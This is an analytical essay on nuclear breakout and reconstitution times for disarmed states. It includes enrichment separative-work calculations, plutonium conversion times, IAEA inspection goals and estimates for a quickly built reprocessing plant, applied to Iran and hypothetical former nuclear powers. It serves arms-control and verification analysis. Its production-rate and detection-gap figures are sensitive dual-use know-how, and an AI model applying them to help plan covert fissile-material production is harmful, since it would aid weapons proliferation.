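# Estimating How Fast a Disarmed State Could Rebuild Nuclear Weapons from Civilian Infrastructure

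## What breakout time measures and why disarmament changes the question

Breakout time is an estimate of how long a state without nuclear weapons would take to make them after deciding to. Governments and analysts have applied the measure mostly to Iran, which built a large uranium enrichment industry while denying that it wanted a bomb. The question also arises for a state that has given up its nuclear weapons. Such a state may still run reactors and fuel plants, hold civilian stocks of weapon-usable material and have citizens who once built warheads. If every nuclear-armed state disarmed, each government would need some idea of how fast the others could rearm.

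A capacity of this kind is generally called nuclear latency. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), a study of Iran's strategy before the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025, treats latency as a spectrum of technologies and skills. A country at the low end might mine uranium and run a research reactor, while one at the high end might have large fuel plants, experts in the relevant explosives and suitable missiles. Latency doesn't imply intent, since many countries have some of it and show no sign of wanting a bomb. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), the political scientist Scott Sagan uses the word only for how quickly a state could build a weapon, which he distinguishes from how well it could manage without foreign help. When a state rebuilds weapons it had eliminated, specialists call this reconstitution.

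### The material and its civilian sources

Every nuclear explosive needs fissile material, which means uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Uranium below 20 percent is called low-enriched, and anything above that is called highly enriched. No physical barrier at 20 percent prevents further enrichment, and a plant that has made reactor fuel has already done more than half of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent.

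Reactors produce plutonium inside their uranium fuel as they run. It stays in the radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant extracts it. Some countries reprocess spent fuel for civilian reasons, to recycle the plutonium as new fuel, and so hold separated plutonium, which needs no enrichment. In *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, Ford (2024), a former US nonproliferation official, points to Japan's tons of separated plutonium and to Germany's part in Urenco, a uranium enrichment consortium. Ford also notes that in 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal report, an early American plan for international control of atomic energy, recognised that a country could seize the nuclear plants on its own soil and that no international guard force could stop it.

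Analysts judge how much material matters using a figure from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium. Inspectors use the figure for planning. It includes an allowance for manufacturing losses, and a real weapon can contain less.

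### Where the clock starts and stops

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020), "breakout" commonly refers to the time a country needs to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, but people often mistake it for the time needed to build the bomb itself. Simon Henderson's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*, published by the Washington Institute, adds a legal sense, in which a state breaks out of its commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a technical sense, in which it achieves a weapons capability before diplomacy or force can stop it.

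A breakout in this technical sense is a dash made openly, or one that others will quickly notice, usually with plants and materials that the state has declared to inspectors. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* uses "sneak-out" for a route through undeclared, secret facilities, and reports that US intelligence thought Iran was more likely to take this route. A state could also combine the two, as in a case the Washington Institute describes in which Iran makes low-enriched uranium at a known plant and finishes enriching it at a small secret one.

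Even for an open dash, breakout time depends on when the clock starts. Leaders may decide to build a weapon months before anyone moves any material, and outsiders may see nothing until some time after that. Breakout time is therefore longest when measured from the decision, shorter from the first diversion of material from civilian use, and shortest from the first detectable act. The state may also have done much of the work before the clock starts. Sagan criticizes a well-known project schedule for a first bomb because its designers assumed that no secret work had taken place before the highly enriched uranium existed.

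The choice of end point matters at least as much, as estimates for Japan show. Japan could turn separated plutonium into the metal parts of a weapon in one to three weeks, going by the IAEA's conversion time for pure plutonium compounds. That figure assumes that the workshops exist, that staff have rehearsed with dummy parts and that everything non-nuclear in the device is ready and tested. Sagan reports that outside observers often say Japan could have nuclear weapons in six months to a year. An internal Japanese government study, carried out after a North Korean nuclear test, reportedly arrived at three to five years. Its end point was a prototype warhead small enough for a missile, and it included the time needed to build a breeder reactor (a type that produces more fissile material than it uses) and expand a reprocessing plant. The longest of these estimates is at least fifty times the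 shortest, but they can all be correct because they have different end points.

### The stages and the longest chain

A rearming state first has to obtain fissile material. It then has to convert that material into metal and shape it into parts. Weaponisation, the work of turning the material into a working weapon, includes these steps as well as designing the weapon, making its non-nuclear components and assembling it. A usable weapon also needs a missile or aircraft to carry it.

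Some of this work can run side by side. Designers can draw, engineers can build and test non-nuclear components, and the air force can prepare its aircraft, all while the centrifuges are still turning. Other steps have to wait. Nobody can cast a metal part from uranium that does not yet exist, and nobody can assemble a device before both the nuclear and the non-nuclear parts are ready. For a single device the total comes to roughly

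T = max(M + C, N) + A

where M is the time to obtain the material, C the time to convert it, N the time to design the weapon and make its non-nuclear parts, and A the time to assemble it. The longer of the two tracks sets the total. Extra money or staff on the shorter track saves no time at all.

Iran's figures show how much this matters. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, records that under the 2015 nuclear deal Iran would have needed at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium, and that US intelligence allowed another year for all the remaining steps. Because officials assumed that Iran could do both at once, they put the total at about one year and not two. By May 2025 the estimate for the material had dropped to probably less than a week. The last published State Department estimate for weaponisation,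 from 2022, was still about a year. On those numbers the headline breakout time had fallen by a factor of more than fifty, while the time to a bomb had hardly moved. (A senior US general spoke in 2023 of "several months" for the weapon and gave no assumptions, so N is itself in dispute.)

For a country with reactors but no separated material, obtaining the material takes longer than preparing the weapon. Sagan recounts estimates published in 1977 by a team under the strategist Albert Wohlstetter. The team gave one year to countries that already had fissile material, assuming they would convert it, design and fabricate the weapon, and prepare a test in parallel. It gave four years to countries that had only spent fuel, because they would first need to build a reprocessing plant, and it assumed the other steps would run alongside construction. Sagan objects that the team never explained how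 a state could make plutonium metal before the plant was working. Conversion, C in the formula, has to follow reprocessing, but the team treated it as a step that could be done while the plant was being built.

The same logic applies to more detailed schedules. In a 2006 study that Sagan also reviews, Robert Harney and colleagues listed 196 tasks between a stock of uranium ore concentrate and a first batch of six weapons. They estimated that the work would take 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 weeks in a crash programme. The crash programme saves less than a quarter of the time because tasks that depend on one another still have to be done in order.

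### Detection and the time left to respond

Breakout time measures how long the violator needs. Other governments care about the response window, which is the breakout time minus the delay before detection. If a state needs a year for an open dash and inspectors notice after two weeks, other governments have fifty weeks to negotiate, impose sanctions or attack. If the same state instead spends three years on a hidden programme and a defector reveals it a month before the end, they have a month. The slower route is more dangerous in this example, but a published breakout time would not show that.

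The IAEA's term "detection time" means the time available to detect a step on the path to a weapon, for instance from the diversion of material to the end of that path. According to IAEA guidance reproduced in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time. Inspectors who only just met that standard could raise the alarm as the state was finishing its last metal part, with little left to do but assembly.

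Arms control negotiators have used a more demanding test. *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* (Fetter and Oelrich, 2010) takes it from Paul Nitze, who told the US Senate during its review of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles that the United States had to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Analysts disagree about what would count as significant after abolition. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Fetter, 1998) lists among the standard reasons for pessimism the belief that a handful of weapons would give a state enormous advantages over adversaries who had none. Fetter and Oelrich argue that a cheating state would need several dozen deliverable weapons, and perhaps as many as a hundred, to break up a conventional counterattack, stop other states from rebuilding, and still have a reserve against losses and misfires. If they are right,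 the relevant breakout time is the time needed to build an arsenal, which is much longer than the time needed to build one bomb. Their view depends partly on how little nuclear monopolies seem to have achieved in past crises, and they concede that a world after abolition would differ from the world of those crises.

They also put a limit on the violator's advantage. A state that revealed a secret arsenal would have perhaps six months to two years to exploit it before others rebuilt their own. In a fully disarmed world, therefore, the victims' reconstitution time matters as much as the violator's.

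### What a former nuclear power keeps

Iran had never built a bomb, and the US estimate of a year for weaponisation explicitly allowed for gaps in Iranian knowledge. A state that has just dismantled an arsenal has no such gaps, because it has design records, the results of past explosive tests and people who have done the work. It may also need less material for each weapon. Established nuclear powers have learned to use less than a significant quantity, while the Arms Control Association expects a state building its first weapon to need the full amount or more.

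Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, break a nuclear weapons capability into fissile material, delivery vehicles, and the people and infrastructure behind them. They use the term "echoes" for the knowledge and institutions that outlast the weapons, and think these are perhaps the hardest part to deal with. In their view, no disarmament is irreversible on purely technical grounds, because a state willing to bear the costs can always start again. Ford goes further and argues that building from scratch would be vastly easier the second time, since everyone now knows it can work and many people understand the basics.

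That argument applies to every country, however. A former nuclear power differs from the others in its practical skill, which fades over time. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and seldom write down, as part of how a weapons complex breaks down. An estimate of breakout time made two years after disarmament may therefore be far too short for the same country forty years later, when the last experienced designers have retired or died.

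Hidden material would matter more than any of this, because it could reduce M to zero. Fetter and Oelrich estimate that inspectors could confirm a country's declared stocks to within about 5 percent. If records were missing or forged, a cheating state could probably count on hiding a fifth of that margin, or 1 percent of everything it had produced. Based on stockpile estimates from the early 2000s, that would be enough for about 600 weapons in Russia, 400 in the United States, 20 in France, 10 each in China and Britain, and about one each in India, Israel and Pakistan, so the worst case mainly concerns Russia and the United States. Material can also remain openly declared. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them, and in 2002 still held 450 to 600 kg of highly enriched uranium under inspection.

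Obtaining delivery systems would delay a former nuclear power even less. It would still have missiles and bombers for conventional use, and Fetter and Oelrich warn that a determined state could adapt its warheads to the fittings that conventional bombs use, so the missiles and bombers would need little or no change.

Breakout time then depends heavily on what the disarming state destroyed. *Setting the Deadline for Nuclear Weapon Destruction* (2019) adopts a test from the former weapon designer Theodore Taylor, under which a warhead counts as destroyed only when its major components would have to be refabricated before they could be used in another warhead. A state that took its warheads apart and stored the pieces would fail this test, and would need to do little more than reassemble them. Breakout time also depends on which factories the state keeps. Fetter and Oelrich note that the more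 a treaty lets states retain, the faster any of them could break out, though the others could then respond just as fast.

Fetter's 1998 collection of familiar objections includes the claim that any disarmed country could "quickly" assemble a new arsenal, from scratch or from civilian material. Sagan asked whether disarmed states could rearm "in five days, five weeks, five months, or five years". The economist Thomas Schelling warned that disarmed rivals would race to rebuild in a crisis, a concern that is strongest if rearming is fast. Five days is conceivable only for a state with hidden warheads or stored components. Five weeks would be plausible for a state that had separated plutonium, working shops and finished non-nuclear parts, and five months for one that had the plutonium and the people but had to re-equip the shops. Five years is almost exactly the length of Harney's 260-week crash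 programme, which starts from uranium ore concentrate and has no enrichment plant.

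## Calculating the time to enrich uranium for a weapon

For a state with enrichment plants, analysts calculate the time to obtain the material (M in the formula above) with the same arithmetic that electricity companies use when they buy reactor fuel. They divide the amount of enrichment needed for one weapon's worth of uranium by the amount the plant can do in a year. The physics is in textbooks and undisputed, but analysts disagree about which numbers to use. In *Recalibrating Tehran's Nuclear Breakout Capability* (2011), Greg Jones calculated that Iran's main plant could make enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb in as little as two months. Other analysts said Iran would need 6 to 24 months.

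### Feed, product and tails

An enrichment plant takes in one stream of uranium, the feed, and puts out two. The product has a larger share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the leftover uranium, or tails, has a smaller share. No uranium disappears on the way through, so the masses have to balance, both for uranium as a whole and for uranium-235 alone. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001), a handout for a course on nuclear economics, gives the two balances. With F, P and W for the masses of feed, product and tails, and f, p and w for the share of uranium-235 in each, they are

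F = P + W

F·f = P·p + W·w

Together they fix the amount of feed for each kilogram of product:

F/P = (p − w) / (f − w)

If the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 percent, the product is 90 percent and the tails are 0.3 percent, then F/P is 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218. The plant needs about 218 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of weapons-grade product, and the other 217 kg comes out as tails. The operator chooses the tails level, usually between 0.2 and 0.4 percent.

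Mass alone is a poor measure of the effort, because some separations are much harder than others. The physicist Paul Dirac dealt with this in 1941. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory*, Dirac assigned every quantity of gas a "value", equal to its mass times a function of its composition. For a uranium-235 share of x, the function is

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

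V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the gas gets purer in either direction, so tails with very little uranium-235 also have a high value. Separative work is the value that comes out of the plant minus the value that went in:

S = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

Separative work is measured in separative work units (SWU). According to MIT's handout, the quantity is useful because in an ideal plant it is proportional to the total flow of material through the machines, and therefore to the equipment and energy needed.

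For the example above, V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Each kilogram of 90 percent uranium then takes

S/P = 1.758 + (217 × 5.771) − (218 × 4.869) ≈ 193 SWU

(using unrounded masses). Twenty-five kilograms would take about 4,800 SWU. To get a time, divide the work by the plant's annual capacity:

time = work required / annual capacity

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculated the enrichment time for Iran in the Washington Institute's 2015 paper *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. He rounded the work for one significant quantity to 5,000 SWU. Iran had about 9,000 working centrifuges of its oldest type, each producing roughly 1 SWU a year. Dividing 5,000 by 9,000 gives 0.56 years, which Heinonen reported as six to seven months.

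### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to weapons grade

Heinonen's estimate fell to three months if Iran started from its stock of 3.5 percent uranium, because partly enriched feed needs less separative work. By the same formula, making 1 kg of 90 percent uranium from 5 percent reactor fuel takes only 20.8 kg of feed and about 43 SWU if the operator leaves the tails at the natural level of 0.711 percent.

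Making 5 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 7.2 SWU per kilogram at 0.3 percent tails, so the 20.8 kg of feed already represents about 150 SWU. The last step adds 43 SWU, which brings the total to 193, the same as enriching directly from natural uranium. The two routes agree exactly because the tails from the last step are natural uranium, which can go back to the start. On these assumptions, 78 percent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches reactor grade. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), by the physicist John Holdren, gives 71 percent because it assumes enrichment to 93 percent and 0.3 percent tails in the last step as well, which makes that step larger.

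A plant has done most of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent by the time it reaches 5 percent, because enrichment consists of removing uranium-238. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, while uranium at 5 percent contains 19. The plant has already removed 121 of the 140 and has much less material left to process. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel, 26 kg of typical research-reactor fuel, or 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material.

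The physicist Richard Garwin published a spreadsheet that does this calculation for an ideal plant. Simon Henderson used it in 2021 for the Washington Institute, with tails at 0.4 percent. Producing one kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium takes 170 separative work units (SWU) from natural uranium, 63 SWU from 3.67 percent enriched uranium (the limit under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran), and fewer than 18 SWU from 19.75 percent enriched uranium.

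Henderson then supposed that Iran had 6,000 SWU of capacity and started from 19.75 percent uranium. In a year, it could make 338 kg of 90 percent product containing 305 kg of uranium-235, which is twelve significant quantities, or one a month. Henderson took the feed supply as given, but by the mass balance, a year at that rate would use nearly 1.6 tonnes of 19.75 percent uranium. If Iran had to start from natural uranium, the same machines would need more than nine months for each significant quantity.

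### A small secret plant

In August 2025, two months after the Israeli and US strikes, Iran Watch published estimates for a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges, about the size of the one Iran originally built in secret at Fordow. It estimated that the machines would fit into an area about twice the size of a professional ice hockey rink. The goal is enough fuel for five weapons, Iran's target in its weapons programme before 2004.

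| Starting material | Feed (kg) | Work (SWU) | Days with 3,132 centrifuges | Days with 1,566 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to" 60 percent | 167 | 560.5 | 15 | 29 |
| "Up to" 5 percent | 2,136 | 5,987 | 153 | 305 |
| Natural uranium | 22,425 | 19,464 | 496 | 992 |

Iran Watch assumed a mixture of three advanced centrifuge types with a combined capacity of about 14,300 SWU a year, or 39 a day. It allowed 20 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent per weapon and set the tails at 0.3 percent. Inspectors describe Iran's material only as enriched "up to" a given level, so Iran Watch assumed 54 percent for the 60 percent stock and 4.5 percent for the 5 percent stock. The bottom row works out at 195 SWU per kilogram, slightly more than the 193 above, because Iran Watch rounded the U-235 content of natural uranium down to 0.7 percent.

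Enrichment in the table's top row takes 3 percent as long as in its bottom row. Work that Iran did years earlier at plants under inspection accounts for nearly all the difference. Halving the number of centrifuges only doubles the time, so the starting material matters far more than the size of the plant. Holdren calculates that if Iran kept just 1 percent of its former centrifuges and a quarter of its uranium enriched to 60 percent, it could make about 70 kg of uranium enriched to 93 percent in four and a half months. Holdren thinks that would be enough for three weapons.

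These are minimum times because Iran Watch left out the time to build the plant, install the centrifuges and prepare them to run, and assumed that Iran could recover the material after the strikes.

### A disarmed power with a commercial plant

Several nuclear-armed states have far more enrichment capacity than Iran ever did. Suppose one of them disarms but keeps a commercial plant with a capacity of 5 million SWU a year. This size is realistic, since the French plant Georges Besse II has a capacity of 7.5 million. At the World Nuclear Association's figure of 140,000 SWU a year per large reactor, the hypothetical plant would supply about 36 reactors. Holdren puts Iran's total capacity before the 2025 strikes at 60,000 to 100,000 SWU a year, which was too little to fuel its one power reactor. The hypothetical plant has at least fifty times that capacity.

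A plant of this size produces about 570 SWU an hour. Making 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural feed takes 4,800 SWU, so the plant would need eight and a half hours under ideal conditions. Starting from 5 percent enriched reactor fuel, which such a plant always has on site, it would need less than two hours.

No operator could enrich uranium as fast as the ideal calculation implies, because the centrifuges are set up to make reactor fuel. The operator would have to rearrange the plant and then wait for it to run steadily. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, compared the ideal calculation with less idealised scenarios for a plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year. The ideal rate, starting from uranium enriched to 5 percent, was about nine significant quantities a day. A more realistic rate was about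 half that, because a hastily rearranged plant wastes some of its separative work.

It also wastes uranium. A month's stock of reactor fuel would yield about 80 significant quantities in the ideal calculation but only 13 in the realistic one. Rearrangement would take additional time. Even so, Goldston and colleagues thought an operator could perhaps complete all the steps to a first significant quantity in days. They describe their scenarios as only a qualitative guide.

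The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* estimates that a state could convert a civilian enrichment plant to weapons-grade production within a few weeks. A plant big enough to fuel about ten reactors could then produce enough uranium for several weapons a week. A plant that fueled a single reactor would need a few weeks to produce enough for a few weapons.

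So M for this state is between several days and several weeks, and enrichment takes up very little of that time. The uranium would then still be a gas, and the state would have to convert it and build the weapon. Holdren reports estimates that making weapons takes a month to a year once a state has the material. Iran was already close to this position before the 2025 strikes. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) estimated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five weapons in about a week. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that US intelligence thought Iran would need three to six months to produce the uranium for one weapon and build the weapon.

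If the disarmed state has kept the non-nuclear parts of its weapons, the total time depends on how quickly it can reconfigure its enrichment plant, convert the uranium and assemble the device. Otherwise, the non-nuclear work will probably take the longest.

Enrichment takes longer if the goal is an arsenal. The Arms Control Association thinks Iran is very unlikely to break out for a single weapon, and notes that planning for several would lengthen the time and raise the risk of detection. For the hundred weapons at the top of Fetter and Oelrich's range, at 25 kg each, the imaginary plant would need 35 days starting from natural uranium. Starting from 5 percent uranium, it would need about 8 days and 52 tonnes of feed, slightly less than the plant makes in a month. These are again ideal figures. In one scenario from Goldston and colleagues, a plant of 4 million SWU steadily produces 12 significant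 quantities a month. At that rate, a hundred would take a little over eight months, giving other governments considerably more time to respond.

### How much the assumptions matter

The time to obtain the material can be written in full as

M = D + (n × m × s) / K

where D is the delay before enrichment starts, n the number of weapons, m the kilograms of enriched uranium for each, s the SWU per kilogram and K the plant's annual capacity.

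K depends on how well the centrifuges perform, which outsiders seldom know exactly. Heinonen gives a range of 0.75 to 1 SWU a year for Iran's oldest type. At the lower figure, the estimate of six to seven months becomes nearly nine months. Iran reported about 10 SWU a year for its most powerful type in large-scale use, while Lincy and Milhollin used 6.6, which they calculated from the plant's actual operation.

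Real plants also perform worse than ideal calculations assume. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, argue that these simple calculations seriously underestimate breakout times for small, less advanced programmes like Iran's. Their calculator corrects for this, based on computer simulations that their institute ran with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. In one of their cases, a secret plant has 3,000 centrifuges of 3.6 SWU each and starts from 4.5 percent uranium. The plain formula with 0.3 percent tails gives 1.7 months for 25 kg, and their calculator gives 2.7 months.

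The earlier simulations, which started from 3.5 percent uranium, gave 2.2 months for a similar plant if each machine produced 5 SWU a year, and 4.5 months if each produced 3. The formula makes time inversely proportional to output, so it would predict an increase from 2.2 months to only 3.7. Together with the halved rate that Goldston and colleagues found for a commercial plant, these results suggest that the ideal enrichment time is too short by a factor of about two. Albright and Burkhard intend their own figures as a realistic minimum rather than a best guess, and they leave out many of the problems that have slowed Iran in practice.

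Both the size and the enrichment level of the starting stock affect s. Albright and Burkhard estimated in 2020 that Iran needed 3.1 months if its stock averaged 4.5 percent enrichment, and 4.6 months, including two-thirds of a month for setting up, if it averaged 3.5 percent. Making 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium took about 900 kg of stock at 4.5 percent, but 1,250 kg at 3.5 percent. Iran had only about 1,110 kg, so at the lower level it would have had to make up the difference from natural uranium, which takes longer. This is why a small change in a stockpile can cause a sudden drop in published breakout times. It is also why the 2015 deal, which aimed for a breakout time of at least a year, capped Iran's stock as well as its centrifuges.

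A disarmed state with a stock of highly enriched uranium, such as fuel kept for its submarines, might not need to enrich any more to build a weapon. Holdren notes that uranium enriched to 60 percent can already fuel a nuclear explosive, though a heavier or less powerful one. The International Panel on Fissile Materials counted 200 tons of highly enriched uranium in reserves for naval reactors in the United States, Russia and the United Kingdom, enough for 8,000 weapons.

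Tails have a smaller effect. If the operator raises them from 0.3 to 0.4 percent, the work to make weapons-grade uranium from natural feed falls by 12 percent, but the plant uses 32 percent more feed. With 5 percent feed, letting the tails rise from 0.3 percent to the natural level saves over a fifth of the work and uses only 9 percent more feed. A power company chooses its tails by weighing the price of uranium against the price of enrichment, but a state in a hurry would waste uranium to save time if it had plenty. Analysts also assume different tails. Lincy and Milhollin assumed 1 percent and got 96 SWU for each weapon from Iran's 60 percent stock. Iran Watch, which had published their estimate, switched to 0.3 percent two months later and got 112 SWU.

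The enrichment time is proportional to m, the amount of uranium needed per weapon. The IAEA's significant quantity corresponds to about 28 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium. Albright and Burkhard use 25 kg. Lincy and Milhollin use 20 kg, of which 16 kg would remain in the finished weapon after losses. They also cite experts who think that as little as 7 kg in the weapon could be enough if Iran accepted a lower yield. Across this range, assuming the same rate of losses, enriching natural uranium for a first weapon at Iran Watch's larger plant would take from about six weeks to four and a half months.

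The delay D is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on what the state has prepared. Albright and Burkhard add about two weeks for setting up existing plants to their estimate of 3.1 months. But the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that a state with its own enrichment industry would need a year or so to build a secret plant. Adding that year to Iran Watch's 15 days makes the total about 25 times as long. If the state finished the plant before it decided to break out, the year would not count toward D.

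For the imaginary commercial plant, M depends almost entirely on D. Halving the plant's output or doubling the uranium in the weapon would add only eight and a half hours to the ideal time. If rearrangement took three weeks, it would last about sixty times as long as the enrichment. A treaty could therefore lengthen M substantially only by slowing the rearrangement or by restricting the plant itself, as some disarmament proposals would.

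## Plutonium from civilian reactors and the inspectors' time standards

If a state already holds separated plutonium, M, the time to obtain the material, is only the time needed to move some from a store to a workshop. If the plutonium is still in spent fuel, the state must first extract it, which takes months with a working reprocessing plant and longer without one. The form of a country's plutonium therefore matters more than the amount, since countries with power reactors usually have enough for many weapons. At the end of 2024, Germany had 131 tonnes of plutonium in spent fuel and practically none separated, according to *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026), from Japan's Cabinet Office. Japan had 191 tonnes in spent fuel and 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil.

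Shortly before his team produced the 1977 estimates that Sagan criticized, Albert Wohlstetter warned in "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" that civilian plutonium could take a country most of the way to a bomb legally. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and some exporters apparently thought this included reprocessing. In a passage quoted by the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis (2009), Wohlstetter mocked the idea as a new natural right to "Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Plutonium". If a state may stockpile separated plutonium under inspection, inspectors have no violation to report until the state starts turning it into weapon parts. That step takes only weeks, which leaves little time to respond.

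### From conversion times to inspection schedules

The IAEA publishes figures for how long that work takes, called conversion times. The table lists those from the 2022 edition of its glossary, alongside the timeliness goals from the 2001 edition, which are targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
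| Separated oxide and other compounds, fresh mixed-oxide fuel, scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Plutonium metal is quickest because the state only has to shape it. The state first has to convert oxide, a common form in civilian stores, to metal. Fresh mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel also contains uranium, and the IAEA expects such mixtures to fall toward the upper end of the one-to-three-week range. Spent fuel takes much longer because it is so radioactive that workers have to process it from behind heavy shielding.

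The goals determine how often inspectors have to visit. To detect a missing significant quantity within a month, they have to check a plutonium store about once a month. They have to check spent fuel four times a year and low-enriched uranium once a year.

Monthly checks are difficult in a working plant. In a booklet from the early 1980s, the IAEA explained that a proper inventory requires stopping the process and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes longer than the seven to ten days in which a state could turn metal into weapon parts. A plant that took inventory every seven to ten days would therefore have no time to produce anything. Four shutdowns a year were the practical limit, and most operators wanted no more than two. Inspectors therefore relied on partial inventories, seals and cameras, and stayed permanently at some of the larger plants.

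The IAEA later relaxed the schedule for spent fuel. In *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, Larrimore, a retired IAEA official, recalls that the goal for spent fuel at reactors rose from three months to a year in countries where the agency had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. These countries had accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. The agency assumed it would probably detect secret preparations for reprocessing. Slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) show routine inspections of ordinary power reactors falling from four a year to one under the protocol. The 2022 glossary defines timely detection without fixed periods, and inspectors now draw up a separate plan for each state.

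### How well founded the figures are

The conversion times amount to an official estimate of part of breakout time. In the formula used so far, they cover C and, for spent fuel and low-enriched uranium, the processing part of M. They leave out transport and final assembly. They are also based on the assumption that workshops are ready and non-nuclear parts are finished, which makes N zero but would have taken a state years of preparation.

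The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of technical experts, recommended these numbers in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines. In its booklet, the IAEA described the conversion times as "obviously rough approximations" and acknowledged that the detection goals reflected policy as well as physics. According to Larrimore, the timeliness goals of the 1970s lasted 40 years, and only the goal for spent fuel changed. However, the booklet gives an inspection goal of two to three weeks for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, and by 2001 the published goal was a month.

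In the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's 2005 paper on timely detection, Thomas Cochran checked the IAEA's shortest conversion time, seven to ten days for metal, against a historical case. He calculated from production and shipping dates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, which fits the IAEA's figure. But this is a single case, and it involved uranium, not plutonium, at a laboratory with top wartime priority.

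Cochran thought three weeks was too long an estimate for converting separated compounds. He was also puzzled by the one-month detection goal, because it is longer than the conversion time it is supposed to match. The booklet suggests this is because the advisers wanted detection times of the same "order of magnitude" as conversion times, by which they meant up to three times as long. For plutonium metal, which takes up to ten days to convert, that gives about a month. By the agency's own figures, a well-prepared state that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could finish making weapon parts about three weeks before inspectors were due to detect the loss.

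Faster inspections would be of limited help. Cochran argued that even perfect detection within a week or two would leave too little time for diplomacy, or even for the IAEA's staff to write a report and its board to pass it to the UN Security Council. This repeats Wohlstetter's objection, which applies to the stockpile itself, however good the inspectors are.

Cochran thought that a state with a reprocessing plant under inspection should be assigned the conversion time for separated compounds rather than the one for spent fuel, because separated plutonium already passes through the plant. Inspectors can measure that flow only to within about 0.5 to 1 percent. At a pilot plant handling 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the uncertainty comes to between half a significant quantity and a whole one each year. At a commercial plant ten times larger, it could reach nearly one a month. Seals, cameras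 and resident inspectors make up for some of this, but the IAEA has said that it cannot calculate how much they add to the chance of detection. GAO (1980), the audit office of the US Congress, concluded that the US decision to defer commercial reprocessing indefinitely had held back research on better safeguards for such plants.

The figure of three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium seems too long for a state with a large enrichment industry. The calculations for a commercial plant gave several days to several weeks to produce the enriched material, and making it into metal parts would take another one to three weeks. The figure is more plausible for a state with a small plant.

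It is also hard to know whether the IAEA meets its goals. Cochran reported that limited resources and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, argues that the agency needs clear and transparent standards before anyone can judge whether its safeguards can cope with more kinds of facilities in more countries. Slides from Nuclear Policy 101 show that the plutonium and highly enriched uranium under safeguards grew from 20 tonnes in 1984 to 420 tonnes in 2019, while the verification budget rose from about $70 million to $160 million before adjusting for inflation. A 2017 paper published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) noted that the agency's annual report for 2015 gave no information on whether inspectors had met their goals.

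In the 1980s the IAEA argued in its defence that a sudden diversion from inspected stocks was unlikely, because a state would know that the next inventory would expose it and could instead leave the treaty legally with three months' notice. These points do not lengthen breakout time, since three months is several times as long as the conversion time for separated plutonium, though they may reassure anyone worried about secret theft.

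### A quickly built reprocessing plant

Most countries with spent fuel have no reprocessing plant, which is why Wohlstetter's team allowed them four years to make a bomb. In a memorandum dated 30 August 1977, the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory presented a conceptual design for a small, simple plant and estimated that it could start operating four to six months after construction began. The plant would produce its first 10 kg of plutonium metal about a week later, and could then produce about 5 kg a day, or more than four significant quantities a week.

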